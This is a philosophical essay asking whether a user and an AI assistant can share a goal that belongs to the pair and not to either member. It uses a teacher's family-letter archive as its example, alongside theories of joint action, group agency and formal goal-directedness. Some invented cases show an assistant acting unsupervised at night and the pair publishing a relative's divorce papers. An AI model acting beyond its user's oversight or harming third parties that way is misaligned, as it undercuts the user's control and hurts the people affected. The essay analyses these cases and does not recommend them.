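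Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, looks for a middle ground between using a tool and acting with a partner. Her model is an adult doing something with a small child, where the adult supplies most of the skill. She calls these asymmetric joint actions, and in the most minimal case only the human has any sense of commitment. This seems to fit many interactions with AI assistants. However, the more of the conditions for joint action the human meets alone, the less reason there is to think that the resulting goal belongs to anyone else.

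Margaret Gilbert bases her account on commitment. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert takes this to suggest that he owes it to her to walk at a pace she can manage. Gilbert holds that people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to commit, and that none of them can then withdraw without the agreement of the rest. Bratman replies that such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but are not essential to them. He gives the example of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together, and argues that the plunderer cannot be obligated to look harder for loot. Gilbert answers that he is obligated, though not morally.

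A language model can produce the words "I'm ready when you are", but it is much less clear that it can hold anyone to a commitment. If the teacher gave up the archive, few people would think she needed the assistant's permission, and if the assistant rebuked her for missing an evening, she would reasonably suspect the company of trying to keep a customer. So Gilbert's conditions are harder for a human-AI pair to meet than Bratman's.

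An obedient assistant raises another difficulty. David Velleman pointed out that we normally intend only what we think is ours to settle, and that a shared activity is supposed to be partly up to the other person. Bratman answers that we can intend more than we control if we can predict what others will do, just as someone can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing if the forecast is good. The teacher can predict that the assistant will go along with almost anything she proposes, so she can easily intend the whole archive. But this also means that she settles what happens with the archive, and the assistant helps her carry it out.

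### Why a shared intention is also the user's

Even if an assistant could meet all of Bratman's conditions, the shared intention would not be a joint goal. The teacher shares an intention to run the archive only if she intends that she and the assistant run it. Running the archive is then one of her goals, and a joint goal is by definition not a goal of the user. The same would be true if her partner were another person.

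Gilbert's view may be an exception. *Joint Guidance* quotes a reading of Gilbert by John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie, on which someone who shares an intention with others can intend something as a member of the group without personally intending to do it. Suppose a couple agreed years ago to give a party every New Year's Eve. Both would now rather stay in, but each still shops and cooks because it is what "we" do. The party might then be a goal of the couple but not of either person alone.

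The teacher and her assistant would be like the couple only if the assistant were a real party to the commitment. If it isn't, the teacher has promised nothing to anyone, and the archive continues because she herself thinks she ought to keep it up.

### When a group is an agent

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states encoding how it would like things to be, and can act on the two together. He uses himself as an example, since he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. List thinks firms, courts and states can meet these conditions as well as people can. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with aims. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to think the agency is real,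 which is the same sort of reason we have for believing in gravity.

This argument does not apply to every group. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. He also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even if they share intentions. We can explain what all these people do by what each of them wants. The members of a group agent, however, may disagree deeply about what it should be trying to do. A company is still an agent if half its board thinks its strategy is a mistake.

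Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, gives criteria for whether a group is an agent. It should act in ways that make sense given goals and beliefs we can identify as the group's, and it should change those beliefs when the evidence available to it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a group would not qualify if we discovered that somebody else's attitudes control or fully explain what it does, or that "the group believes this" only summarizes what its members believe. Both objections could apply to a human-AI pair, because the teacher's wishes or the company's might explain everything the pair does.

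Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, calls an agent of this kind an aggregate subject, meaning a subject whose parts are themselves subjects. He compares it to a barrier made of protesters. The barrier consists only of protesters but is distinct from them, since it remains when one leaves and another takes her place. A pair could perhaps survive a change of model in this way, but if someone else replaced the teacher, it would be a different pair.

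### Three reviewers and a letter

The best-known argument that a group can have attitudes of its own comes from voting. In the following invented case, the teacher has added two AI reviewers, built on different models. The three of them have agreed to publish a letter only if it is genuine, no living relative would mind, and it is interesting. They disagree about one letter:

| | Genuine? | Relatives content? | Interesting? | Publish? |
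|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them has a reason not to publish, so if they vote directly on the letter, they reject it unanimously. But every premise passes by two votes to one, and they have agreed to publish any letter that passes all three. If they follow their votes on the premises, the group publishes a letter that none of its members thinks it should publish.

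Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will run into this dilemma, and that such groups are bound to resolve it by being rational as a group, even if that means departing from what their members think. A group that accepted all three premises and still rejected the letter would be contradicting itself, and nobody could say what its policy was the next time a similar letter came up. When a group lets its past judgments constrain its later ones, we need to know those judgments, not just its members' opinions, to predict what it will do.

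One objection is that the members themselves sustain the procedure. If the teacher follows it because she wants the archive to be consistent, then her own wish explains why a letter that she would have rejected is online. She could also get round the procedure by pretending to think that the relatives would mind. The premise that they wouldn't mind would then fail by two votes to one, and the letter would stay out, as she wanted. The group's verdict is independent of its members only as long as they vote honestly and accept the result.

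The example also depends on the reviewers being different. If they were copies of one model and always voted alike, they would win the vote on every premise, and the group's conclusion would be the same as theirs.

With one person and one assistant, a majority means both of them. If the pair accepts a premise only when both do, it accepts all three premises only when each of them does, and neither can object to the conclusion. The pair can still reach a conclusion that both reject if they divide the questions between them. Suppose the teacher decides whether letters are genuine and the assistant decides whether the relatives would mind. She thinks that a letter is genuine but would upset people, while the assistant calculates that it would upset nobody but is probably a forgery. Each would reject the letter, but each answers yes to their own question, so the letter goes online if it is interesting.

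### A decision that neither would make alone

People often divide questions with an assistant in roughly this way, using its facts and their own priorities. In another invented case, the teacher is considering whether to post a photograph from a cousin's wedding, and the risk is that someone in the family will complain. She would post it if the risk were below 5 per cent, but she believes that it is 10. The assistant estimates 3 per cent but would itself advise posting only below 1. They use her threshold and its estimate:

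| | Estimated risk | Posts if risk is below | Posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 10% | 5% | No |
| Assistant alone | 3% | 1% | No |
| Pair | 3% | 5% | Yes |

Neither would have posted the photograph without the other, and it would be misleading to credit the decision to just one of them. It is reasonable to call it a joint decision.

It is not yet a joint goal, partly because the values in it are still the teacher's. Let $b$ be the benefit of posting the photograph without trouble, $c$ the cost of a complaint, and $r$ the risk of one. Posting is worthwhile if

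$$(1-r)\,b - r\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

A threshold of 5 per cent therefore means that she counts a complaint as 19 times as bad as a trouble-free post is good. The assistant's threshold of 1 per cent would make it 99 times as bad. The pair acts on her figure of 19. The assistant has contributed a fact, as a weather forecast does for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she believes what the assistant told her, she would now post the photograph by herself, so the assistant has influenced her beliefs in the ordinary way.

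The other reason is that a decision can be over in a minute, while a system with a goal must keep adjusting what it does. *Joint Guidance* describes two climbers who agree to lean back over a cliff on the count of three. At that moment both faint from fear, fall into the right position and descend in perfect time. Their plan led to the descent, but neither of them was controlling it. Similarly, if the teacher and her assistant posted the photograph and did nothing when the website rejected it, there would have been a joint decision but no goal.

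A joint goal requires something closer to what the economist Robert Sugden called autonomy, a property Butterfill uses to pick out the interesting aggregate agents. A group has autonomy if it can act on an objective that ranks one thing above another even when every member has the opposite preference. In Sugden's example, every member prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs higher. According to Butterfill, this could happen if the members all think of themselves as parts of a larger agent and ascribe the same preferences to it. Each member then works out which combination of actions would best satisfy those preferences and does their part.

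Suppose the teacher would rather post weekly, and the assistant would also recommend weekly posts if she asked it in a fresh session. But a file in the shared folder says that the archive posts daily, and every evening both of them work out what the archive needs. If they also worked around obstacles to the daily post, the pair would be pursuing daily posting even though both members rank it below weekly posting. This case is a much better candidate for a joint goal than the photograph.

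The teacher probably does want to follow the file's instructions, or she would ignore them, but that is not the same as wanting daily posts. If the instructions changed from daily to weekly, she would happily post weekly. Posting daily is her goal only in the sense that a shop assistant has the goal of selling whatever is on the shelves.

It is also unclear how such an arrangement starts. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that on Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, and it is hard to see how they could do this unless they were already an agent. A human-AI pair may avoid this problem because one party can set up the arrangement alone. The teacher might have written the line about daily posts in a burst of enthusiasm in April and then stopped caring. The pair would still have the goal, which began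 as hers.

### Hybrid collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) applies the theory of group agents directly to people and AI systems. It argues that a human and an AI can form what it calls a "functional hybrid collective agent", even though the AI isn't conscious, if they meet three criteria:

- Goal alignment: the parts share a unified set of goals.
- Functional complementarity: each part contributes abilities that the other lacks, as when an AI system finds patterns in thousands of scans and a doctor judges what they mean for a particular patient.
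- Stable interactivity: the two keep working together reliably and recalibrate when something goes wrong.

The paper answers two objections. The first is cognitive bloat, the worry that an agent would have no limits if every useful thing counted as part of it. A scholar who uses Google while writing a paper would temporarily have Google's servers as part of her mind, which the paper calls absurd. It answers that a component counts only if it is deeply built into how the system processes information and plays a vital role there. The second objection, from the philosopher Robert Rupert, is that notebooks do not behave like memory, since an old entry does not interfere with a new one. The paper replies that an AI system, unlike a notebook, changes through use.

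This is only partly true of the teacher's assistant. Only its notes change, so it is closer to Rupert's notebook than the reply suggests, although old notes can affect how the model uses new ones. By the paper's own account, measuring the deep integration it describes is still a big challenge. Until someone can measure it, the answer to cognitive bloat won't provide a usable test.

The other objection is that an AI system lacks practical reason, the human capacity to act on values and lived experience, so a person can use it but cannot act with it. The paper replies that acting together requires only reliable patterns of mutual response. For example, a radiologist learns when to trust an AI system's confidence levels, feedback improves the system, and the two get better at finding tumours without sharing any experience. This reply is convincing about acting together, but the paper also treats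 human judgment about values as a crucial component of the hybrid agent, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to value anything the human doesn't.

The requirement of goal alignment makes this problem worse. If the parts must share the system's goals, then every goal of the system is also a goal of the user, which by definition rules out a joint goal distinct from the user's. The paper adds that the human keeps continuous control over the system's goals. Its example of genuine agency is a flood rescue in which drones depart from the preset protocol to get civilians out first. The drones change only the means, because the human operators wanted an effective rescue all along.

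The paper also allows a weaker reading, because it endorses the idea that a hybrid system's overall goals can emerge from the interaction and be spread across the network. This is consistent with goal alignment if the parts share only a broad goal. The teacher and the assistant might both be working to preserve the family's history without either having the more specific aim of posting every day. Her control doesn't rule this out either, since she might never change that aim even though she could.

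But the emergent properties the paper describes are not always goals. In one example, a hiring committee relies on a biased AI system to screen applicants and discriminates more than its members would have without it. Like the traffic jam on the circuit, this is an effect of combining the committee with the system, and nothing in the example makes it a goal.

It is also doubtful that a collective agent needs shared goals. On List's account, a firm can be an agent even when its members disagree about its objectives. A defender of joint goals would do better to replace the requirement of goal alignment with a requirement that the human and the AI respond to each other in ways that serve the joint goal, whatever their individual goals.

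### Does the pair act only through the user?

A simple argument would make all of this unnecessary:

1. The pair acts only through the user.
2. Whoever acts toward an outcome has that outcome as a goal.
3. So every goal of the pair is a goal of the user.

The claim that the pair acts only through the user is true of some pairs. If the assistant can only write text, the teacher has to scan the letters, upload the posts and phone the cousins. But many assistants can do more. Suppose hers runs on a schedule, and at three in the morning, while she is asleep, it publishes a post and emails twelve readers to ask for letters. List describes AI systems that operate relatively freely and make decisions with serious consequences as agents in their own right, and he treats some more limited systems as advanced tools. Whether her assistant is an agent or a tool, the pair has acted here without acting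 through her.

The assistant may have been acting for her, since she set up the schedule, but authorising an action is different from performing it. A woman who gives her solicitor full authority to sell her house has not negotiated with the buyer. Who is responsible for the emails is a separate question. The example shows only that a pair can act without the user, since the goal behind the emails could still be the assistant's alone.

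Whether it is true that whoever acts toward an outcome has it as a goal depends on what "acts toward" means. If it means "tries to bring about", the claim is true, but the argument then works only if the teacher is trying to bring about everything that the pair is pursuing, which is the point in dispute. If it means "does things that help to bring about", the claim is false. The standard counterexample is employees, who can help to bring about an outcome without having it as a goal.

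The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in the United States whose rocket research is funded by a government that wants to win the space race. He chose the field for the money, and he hopes to raise a family and pay his mortgage. His work helps his country beat the Soviet Union, but he does not care at all whether it wins. A clerk who pays a supermarket's suppliers may likewise have no interest in its plan to drive a rival out of business.

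The comparison between the teacher and an employee is imperfect. When the clerk pays a supplier, other people are keeping track of the supermarket's plan and will change her instructions if it starts to fail. In a pair, only the teacher and the assistant can do this. If the teacher takes every action that keeps the archive going, notices when something is wrong, and thinks of another way, then she has the archive as a goal, because having a goal means doing these things.

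The argument therefore does not prove that joint goals are impossible, but a version of it rules out many cases. When an assistant can only write text, a joint goal is possible only if the teacher carries out the actions but does not adapt them herself. When the website closes, for example, she would not look for another, but she would sign up to one that the assistant found. The assistant would also have to be unlikely to look for another website when working with a different user, even if it had the same notes. This might be the case if it looks only because the teacher mentions each evening that the site is still down, which she does out of habit and without wanting anything done.

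## Formal definitions of a goal, applied to a pair

Deciding whether a goal belongs to the teacher, the assistant or the pair has so far relied on informal judgements about what each would do. With a formal definition, two people who disagreed could at least do the same calculation or run the same test. The definitions that follow come from research on AI systems, and their standard example is a mouse looking for cheese. They are more useful for ruling out joint goals in the archive than for finding them.

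### Agents made of agents

Agents often consist of other agents. A corporation, for example, consists of departments, which consist of people. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls the larger agent a superagent and its parts subagents. He has no satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real superagent from several agents who happen to be together. In practice he uses Dennett's intentional stance, so a group is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict what it does. He is interested in systems where it is useful to treat at least two levels as agents, such as both a corporation and its employees.

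A superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. Kulveit mentions a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency. A human-AI pair could similarly be an agent with one modest goal, while the person in it has hundreds.

Kulveit claims that there is no good mathematical theory of such systems, at least as far as he knows. He has three requirements for one:

- It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level. If the theory starts with agents who vote, and the result of the vote is a contract, it has turned agents into something else.
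- It should be expressive enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels, or a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- Its objects should represent intentions, which means that they need something like goals and beliefs.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a May 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he explained why this is difficult. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries, but not for the relation between a group and its members. In his example, the members of a cult seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, but if you ask them, they approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer, match the cult's. The teacher could be in a much milder version of this situation. If she has come to want whatever the archive needs, a theory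 that compares only her present preferences with the pair's will show perfect agreement.

Kulveit told Filan that existing theories each lack something. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, describes how members shape a group, but it can't easily express a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, contain no goals. Market models describe influence in both directions, but he suspects they are too limited.

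Kulveit has more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of belief. On this theory, someone who wants to hold a cup of tea predicts that she will be holding one, then moves her hand to make the prediction come true. The belief "There will be a post tonight" could then be the same type of object whether it belonged to the teacher, the assistant or the pair. But he says the mathematics of active inference is unfinished.

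### Two coins

A commenter on Kulveit's post sketched a deliberately simple model of when a group has an intent of its own. Let $D$ be the decisions that an agent can make, $W$ the possible states of the world and $O$ the possible outcomes. A known process $G$ gives the probability of each outcome $o$ for every decision $d$ and world $w$. We can ascribe intent to an agent that makes the decision $d^*$ if there are some beliefs $\zeta$ and some utility function $u$ for which $d^*$ is strictly better than every other decision, where the value of a decision is

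$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\zeta(d),\;o\sim G(d,w)}\,[u(o)]$$

Here $\zeta(d)$ is what the agent believes about the world if it decides on $d$, and the whole expression is the agent's expected utility under those beliefs.

To apply the test to a group $A$, we treat its members' decisions as one combined decision, and count everyone else's decisions as part of the world:

$$D_A=\prod_{i\in A}D_i,\qquad W_A=\Big(\prod_{i\notin A}D_i\Big)\times W$$

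Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. We can ascribe intent to each agent alone. For example, one agent might want the two results to match, but believe that if it chooses heads or tails, the other will do the opposite. Tossing then gives it a 50% chance of a match rather than none.

We cannot ascribe intent to two agents together when each decides by tossing a coin. A single agent in control of both decisions could choose any of the four combinations with certainty, while tossing both coins would give it only the average of their values. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so no utility function makes tossing both coins strictly best. If the teacher and the assistant each picked at random which side of the family to feature, each might have a purpose in doing so, but on this model the resulting mixture would not be a purpose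 of the pair.

In other cases, the model lets us ascribe intent too easily. Suppose two cyclists can each brake or ride on. They collide only if both ride on, and both do. If we assign a utility of 1 to a collision and 0 to everything else, their combined decision is the best one available, so we can ascribe to them a collective intent to crash. By the same reasoning, we can ascribe to the teacher and the assistant an intent to publish even if the teacher supplies a letter and the assistant publishes it on only one evening.

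Even where the model allows a collective intent, we can always ascribe the same intent to each member. To ascribe it to the teacher, we give her the pair's utility function and the belief that the assistant will do its part whatever she does. Her best option is then to do her own part. We can therefore use the model to show that two agents can each have an intent while the pair has none, but not to show that the pair has a goal its members lack.

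### Changing the consequences

The coin model depends only on what the agents actually do. Kenton and colleagues also consider what a system would do if its actions had different consequences. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose 75 per cent of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left.

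To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes one feature of this world at a time, keeps the others fixed, and gives the mouse enough attempts to learn the change. If she moves the cheese mostly to the left, the mouse should start going left. If she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it should choose left to end up on the right.

She then cuts some of the connections. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, how it chooses should stop depending on where the cheese is, which shows that the earlier dependence was due to the choice's consequences. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, how it chooses should stop depending on changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse's position was only a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

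The same method could show whether the archive is a means or an end. Suppose the teacher says that she posts letters so that her family will be remembered, and then learns that none of her relatives opens the website. If she goes back to the booklet, the archive was a means. If the daily posts continue as before, someone or something has the archive as an end. The experimenter can find out who or what by keeping the assistant's way of responding fixed and seeing whether the teacher adapts when the consequences change, then keeping the teacher's way of responding fixed and seeing whether the assistant adapts.

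### One agent or two

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One common design has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues find that both parts are agents. The critic's goal is for its estimates to match the actual reward, and the actor's goal is to take the action the critic rates highest. If the environment changes so that a different action brings the most reward, the critic revises its estimates and the actor then changes its action to match.

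Neither the actor nor the critic has obtaining reward as its goal, but together they steer towards it. Kenton and colleagues accept that it is also accurate to describe the system more coarsely, as a single agent that pursues reward. They warn that someone who modelled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

This is very close to a joint goal. In an invented human version, the teacher guesses how many people will read each draft and cares only about being right. The assistant publishes whichever draft she rates highest. When readers lose interest in recipes and start to prefer wartime letters, her guesses change and so do the posts. The pair pursues popularity, although she doesn't want it and the assistant would follow her ratings just as readily if she were rating spelling.

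However, an engineer combines an actor and a critic to obtain reward, so the goal already belongs to someone outside the system. If a company wanted more readers and so designed the assistant to use people's guesses in this way, popularity would be the company's goal.

The method can also count two agents as one. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot take turns acting and share one utility function. The person knows what she prefers, while the robot has to infer it from what she does. Because the method groups decisions by the goals they serve, it assigns both players' decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it in later work. It matters here because the game resembles a teacher and a helpful assistant who both want the booklet finished. The method would count them as one agent, but their goal would not be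 a joint goal, because the teacher also has it.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Kenton and colleagues' test determines only whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. Roughly, it measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

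The calculation starts with a set of decisions $D$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ that represents the supposed goal. A system might pursue the goal well or badly, so for each level of success that is possible, we find the most random policy that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. We then choose the policy that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, $\pi$, and compare it with a random guess:

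$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the set of most random policies, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information the system can use when it makes decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has for that decision.

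MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It is 0.19 in the units of natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. For an invented version of the archive, suppose that the only decision each evening is whether to post or not, and that a post goes up on nine evenings out of ten. The best prediction is then "90 per cent likely to post", and the score is

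$$1-\big(-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\big)=1-0.469=0.531\ \text{bits}$$

The score would be 0 if they posted on half of the evenings and 1 bit if they never missed one. It would also be 0.531 if they posted on only one evening in ten, because reliably avoiding an outcome is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably reaching it. A minus sign can mark cases of avoidance.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid world where an agent has to cross beside a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it off course. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. When it moved as well as possible but had an easier goal, with three target squares in a row instead of one, its score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Many ways of behaving do well at an easy goal, so doing well at it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But when the algorithm searched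 for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed above 30, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to be strongly pursuing a narrower goal than the one it had.

For the archive, "preserving the family's history" is therefore a poor goal to test, because almost anything the teacher and the assistant do together would serve it. "A new post on a public site every day" is much easier to fail at, so success is better evidence. The record of their evenings is still not enough to calculate a score, because that also requires knowing what other choices would have led to.

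The decisions in the formula need not all belong to one individual, so we can include both the teacher's and the assistant's, though MacDermott and colleagues do not try this with a pair. In another invented example, a post appears only if the teacher supplies a letter and the assistant publishes it, and each independently does so on nine evenings out of ten. The pair scores 1.06 bits for the goal of getting a post online, twice as high as in the earlier example. Measured separately, the teacher and the assistant each score 0.531 for the same goal, which adds up to 1.06. The pair scores higher only because it makes two decisions, and treating it as one agent does not improve the prediction.

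### What a joint goal has to add

A high score for the pair is therefore not enough. For a joint goal, ascribing the goal to the pair must predict what happens better than ascribing any goals to its members separately, with their influence on each other included. If $B$ is what the pair does in new circumstances and $g$ is the supposed joint goal, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(B\mid \text{pair has } g)\big]\;>\;\max_{g_1,\,g_2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(B\mid \text{user has } g_1,\ \text{AI has } g_2)\big]$$

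$g_2$ includes any goal that the developer has given the AI. The account on the right must include the members' influence on each other, because otherwise ordinary influence would look like a joint goal. For example, if the assistant persuades the teacher to post daily, an account that leaves out their conversation will fail to predict the daily posts. The account that gives the pair a joint goal will then predict better only because the other account is incomplete.

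The theory that the pair has a goal must be compared with the best available rival. Suppose, in an invented case, that the archive survives four disruptions: the website closes, the scanner breaks, the letters run out and the teacher goes on holiday. The theory that the pair has the archive as a goal gave a 90 per cent chance of survival each time. The theory that the teacher wants a booklet and the assistant wants to please her gave 50 per cent. The first theory therefore made the whole sequence about ten times as probable as the second did ($0.9^4/0.5^4\approx 10.5$). But the theory that the teacher simply wants the archive also gives 90 per cent each time, so the sequence does not favour the first theory over this one.

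To test this condition fairly, we should compare accounts of similar simplicity, using predictions made in advance. Without these limits, one could object that no pair will ever meet the condition, because a sufficiently detailed account of the teacher and the assistant will predict everything the pair does. Such an account might include the teacher's habits of complaining when the website is down and ringing cousins when letters are short. But if we add each habit only after seeing it, the account explains every past disruption without predicting the next one.

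Even then, the condition excludes the teacher who likes guessing how many readers a draft will get and her assistant. A simple account based on her wish to guess correctly and the assistant's habit of following her ratings predicts every post, so we don't need to add that the pair wants to be popular. A looser condition would include this pair, which does steer towards popularity though neither member is aiming for it, but it would also include far too many other systems, such as the wheat market. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises until supply and demand balance again, although no farmer or baker is trying to balance them. Economists can explain this from what the farmers and bakers want, without treating the market as an agent.

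A stronger candidate is the pair that posts daily because a file in the shared folder describes the archive as posting daily, though each would choose weekly posts if asked separately. If we ascribe to each only a preference for weekly posts, we will wrongly predict weekly posts. A critic can reply that each also has the goal of doing whatever the archive needs. That correctly predicts daily posts, but only by referring to what the archive needs, which a defender of joint goals could call the pair's goal under another name. Whether the condition can ever be met depends largely on whether such goals count as each member's own. They probably should if the teacher would explain her evenings this way herself, because following the file is then something she wants to do. If she has never thought about it and just does her part, the defender has a better case.

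### Many goals fit the same behaviour

We can always invent a goal that a system pursues perfectly, such as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for such a goal, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the goal of producing its own text would tell us little. They avoid the problem by defining goals over outcomes rather than actions. For the archive, the target could be the number of letters online at the end of the month, rather than the act of posting one. Another solution is to penalise complicated goals.

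Neither solution separates a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it will seem at least as strongly directed at the intermediate thing as at the final one. If the teacher wants her family to be remembered, and her choices can affect this only through the archive, MEG will give the archive at least as high a score as the remembering. Cutting the connection between the two, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse, would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that watching how behaviour changes under interventions may help tell real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

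Another worry is that the definitions admit things as simple as thermostats. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score a full bit on each decision, more than the pair that misses one evening in ten. This isn't really an error in MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how sophisticated the system is. But a thermostat has no goal in the sense used for pairs, because it doesn't switch to another way of warming the room when the heater breaks.

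Unlike the thermostat, the assistant has a way to learn that the heater is broken, because someone can tell it, even though its weights do not change in ordinary use. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to explain to people that the consequences of their actions have changed. The same is true of a language model, at least while the explanation stays in its context or notes.

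### Where the observer draws the line

The result of any of these tests depends on what the observer includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues show that if the model omits an agent's real goal but includes something that leads to it, their method will label that thing as the goal. If the model omits a decision but includes its effects, the method will label the effects as decisions. An observer who leaves out whether the family is remembered will therefore conclude that the archive is an end in itself. One who leaves out the company's decision to train its assistant to suggest next steps will conclude that the assistant makes the decision. It seems that people could create or abolish joint goals just by choosing what to include in the model.

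A goal can seem to belong to the pair only because the model leaves something out. If adding the company to the model shows that the goal follows from the company's training, it was not a joint goal. An observer can't include everything, but she can include the most likely rival explanations and check whether the pair still appears to have the goal. Kenton and colleagues also advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and change, which rules out vague ones such as "the spirit of the collaboration".

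Sometimes there are several equally good ways to draw the boundaries of a system. An economist might describe an ant colony as a market in which strong scent trails work like high prices, while a biologist might describe it as one organism and a cognitive scientist as a system for processing information. All three can predict where the ants will go. But the choice of description can affect whether a system seems aligned. A company run entirely by AI systems could follow every market rule and carry out its stated objectives perfectly, and still take part in a race between companies that leaves everyone worse off.

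Whether the archive looks aligned also depends on which agent we consider. The assistant alone seems aligned with the teacher, because it does what she asks every evening and she is pleased with it. If we treat the pair as an agent that has to put something online every day, we may notice that it posted the cousin's divorce papers because there was nothing else in the folder that night. That agent is badly aligned with the cousin, and with the teacher's own wish in January to make something her relatives would enjoy. These judgements are compatible because they are about different agents. But someone who considered only the assistant would try to improve the archive by making the assistant follow the teacher's requests more closely, and the pair would still need something to post every day.

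## How repeated conversation could produce a new goal

A definition can help us decide whether a pair has a goal, but it doesn't explain how the goal could arise. The teacher wanted a booklet, but several processes could lead her and her assistant to the archive without anyone planning it. They might influence each other until they agree, each agreement might make the next more likely, or the conversation might keep moving in a direction that neither of them controls. The archive might also have begun with a piece of text that spreads from one pair to another. All of these would change what the pair does, but it is harder to tell whether they would create a goal or only drift, meaning a change that nothing works to preserve.

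### Meeting in the middle

In the following invented model, a number represents how large an audience each party favours, from 0 for a booklet to 1 for a public archive with a post every day. The teacher starts at 0 and the assistant at 1. Every evening she moves 20 per cent of the way towards its position, and it moves 10 per cent of the way towards hers. If $u$ is the user's position and $m$ the model's, then

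$$u_{t+1}=u_t+0.2\,(m_t-u_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t+0.1\,(u_t-m_t)$$

After one evening, the teacher is at 0.2 and the assistant is at 0.9. The gap shrinks by 30 per cent each evening, so after ten evenings it is less than 0.03. Both approach 0.667, two-thirds of the way from the teacher's starting position to the assistant's, because the teacher moves twice as far each evening as the assistant does.

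The pair reached a medium-sized archive by drift, though someone who saw only the result might think they had been aiming for it. Suppose a niece then persuades the teacher to think smaller, which moves her down by 0.3. If 0.667 were a goal, the two would work their way back to it. Instead they settle at 0.567. If the niece had moved her up by the same amount, they would have settled at 0.767. The process brings the teacher and the assistant into agreement, but it doesn't return them to the size they had agreed on before.

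The model leaves out that the assistant's weights do not change in ordinary use, so its training may keep pulling it towards larger audiences, while the teacher's original wish keeps pulling her towards the booklet. Suppose that every evening she also moves 10 per cent of the way back to 0, and the assistant 10 per cent of the way back to 1. She then settles at 0.5 and it settles at 0.75, and they return to these positions after any push. The pair now has an attractor that neither party chose. But it is just a balance between two pulls, like the height at which an object hangs between two springs, and we have no reason to call that height a goal of the object and the springs.

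### When agreement feeds on itself

Two parties can also push each other further than either would have gone alone. The teacher says she quite likes the idea of a public archive, the assistant tells her it is a wonderful idea, and she likes it more. In another invented model, $x$ is the pair's enthusiasm for the archive, from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and each evening $x$ becomes $\tanh(1.5x)$. Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1, so a slight enthusiasm grows by nearly half each evening at first, then more slowly as it approaches a limit.

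If the pair starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.58 after five evenings and 0.85 after ten, then settles at about 0.86. If a rude comment from a stranger lowers it to 0.5, it is back at 0.85 within five evenings. This looks much more like a goal than the compromise did, because the pair settles at a new value and returns to it after a disturbance.

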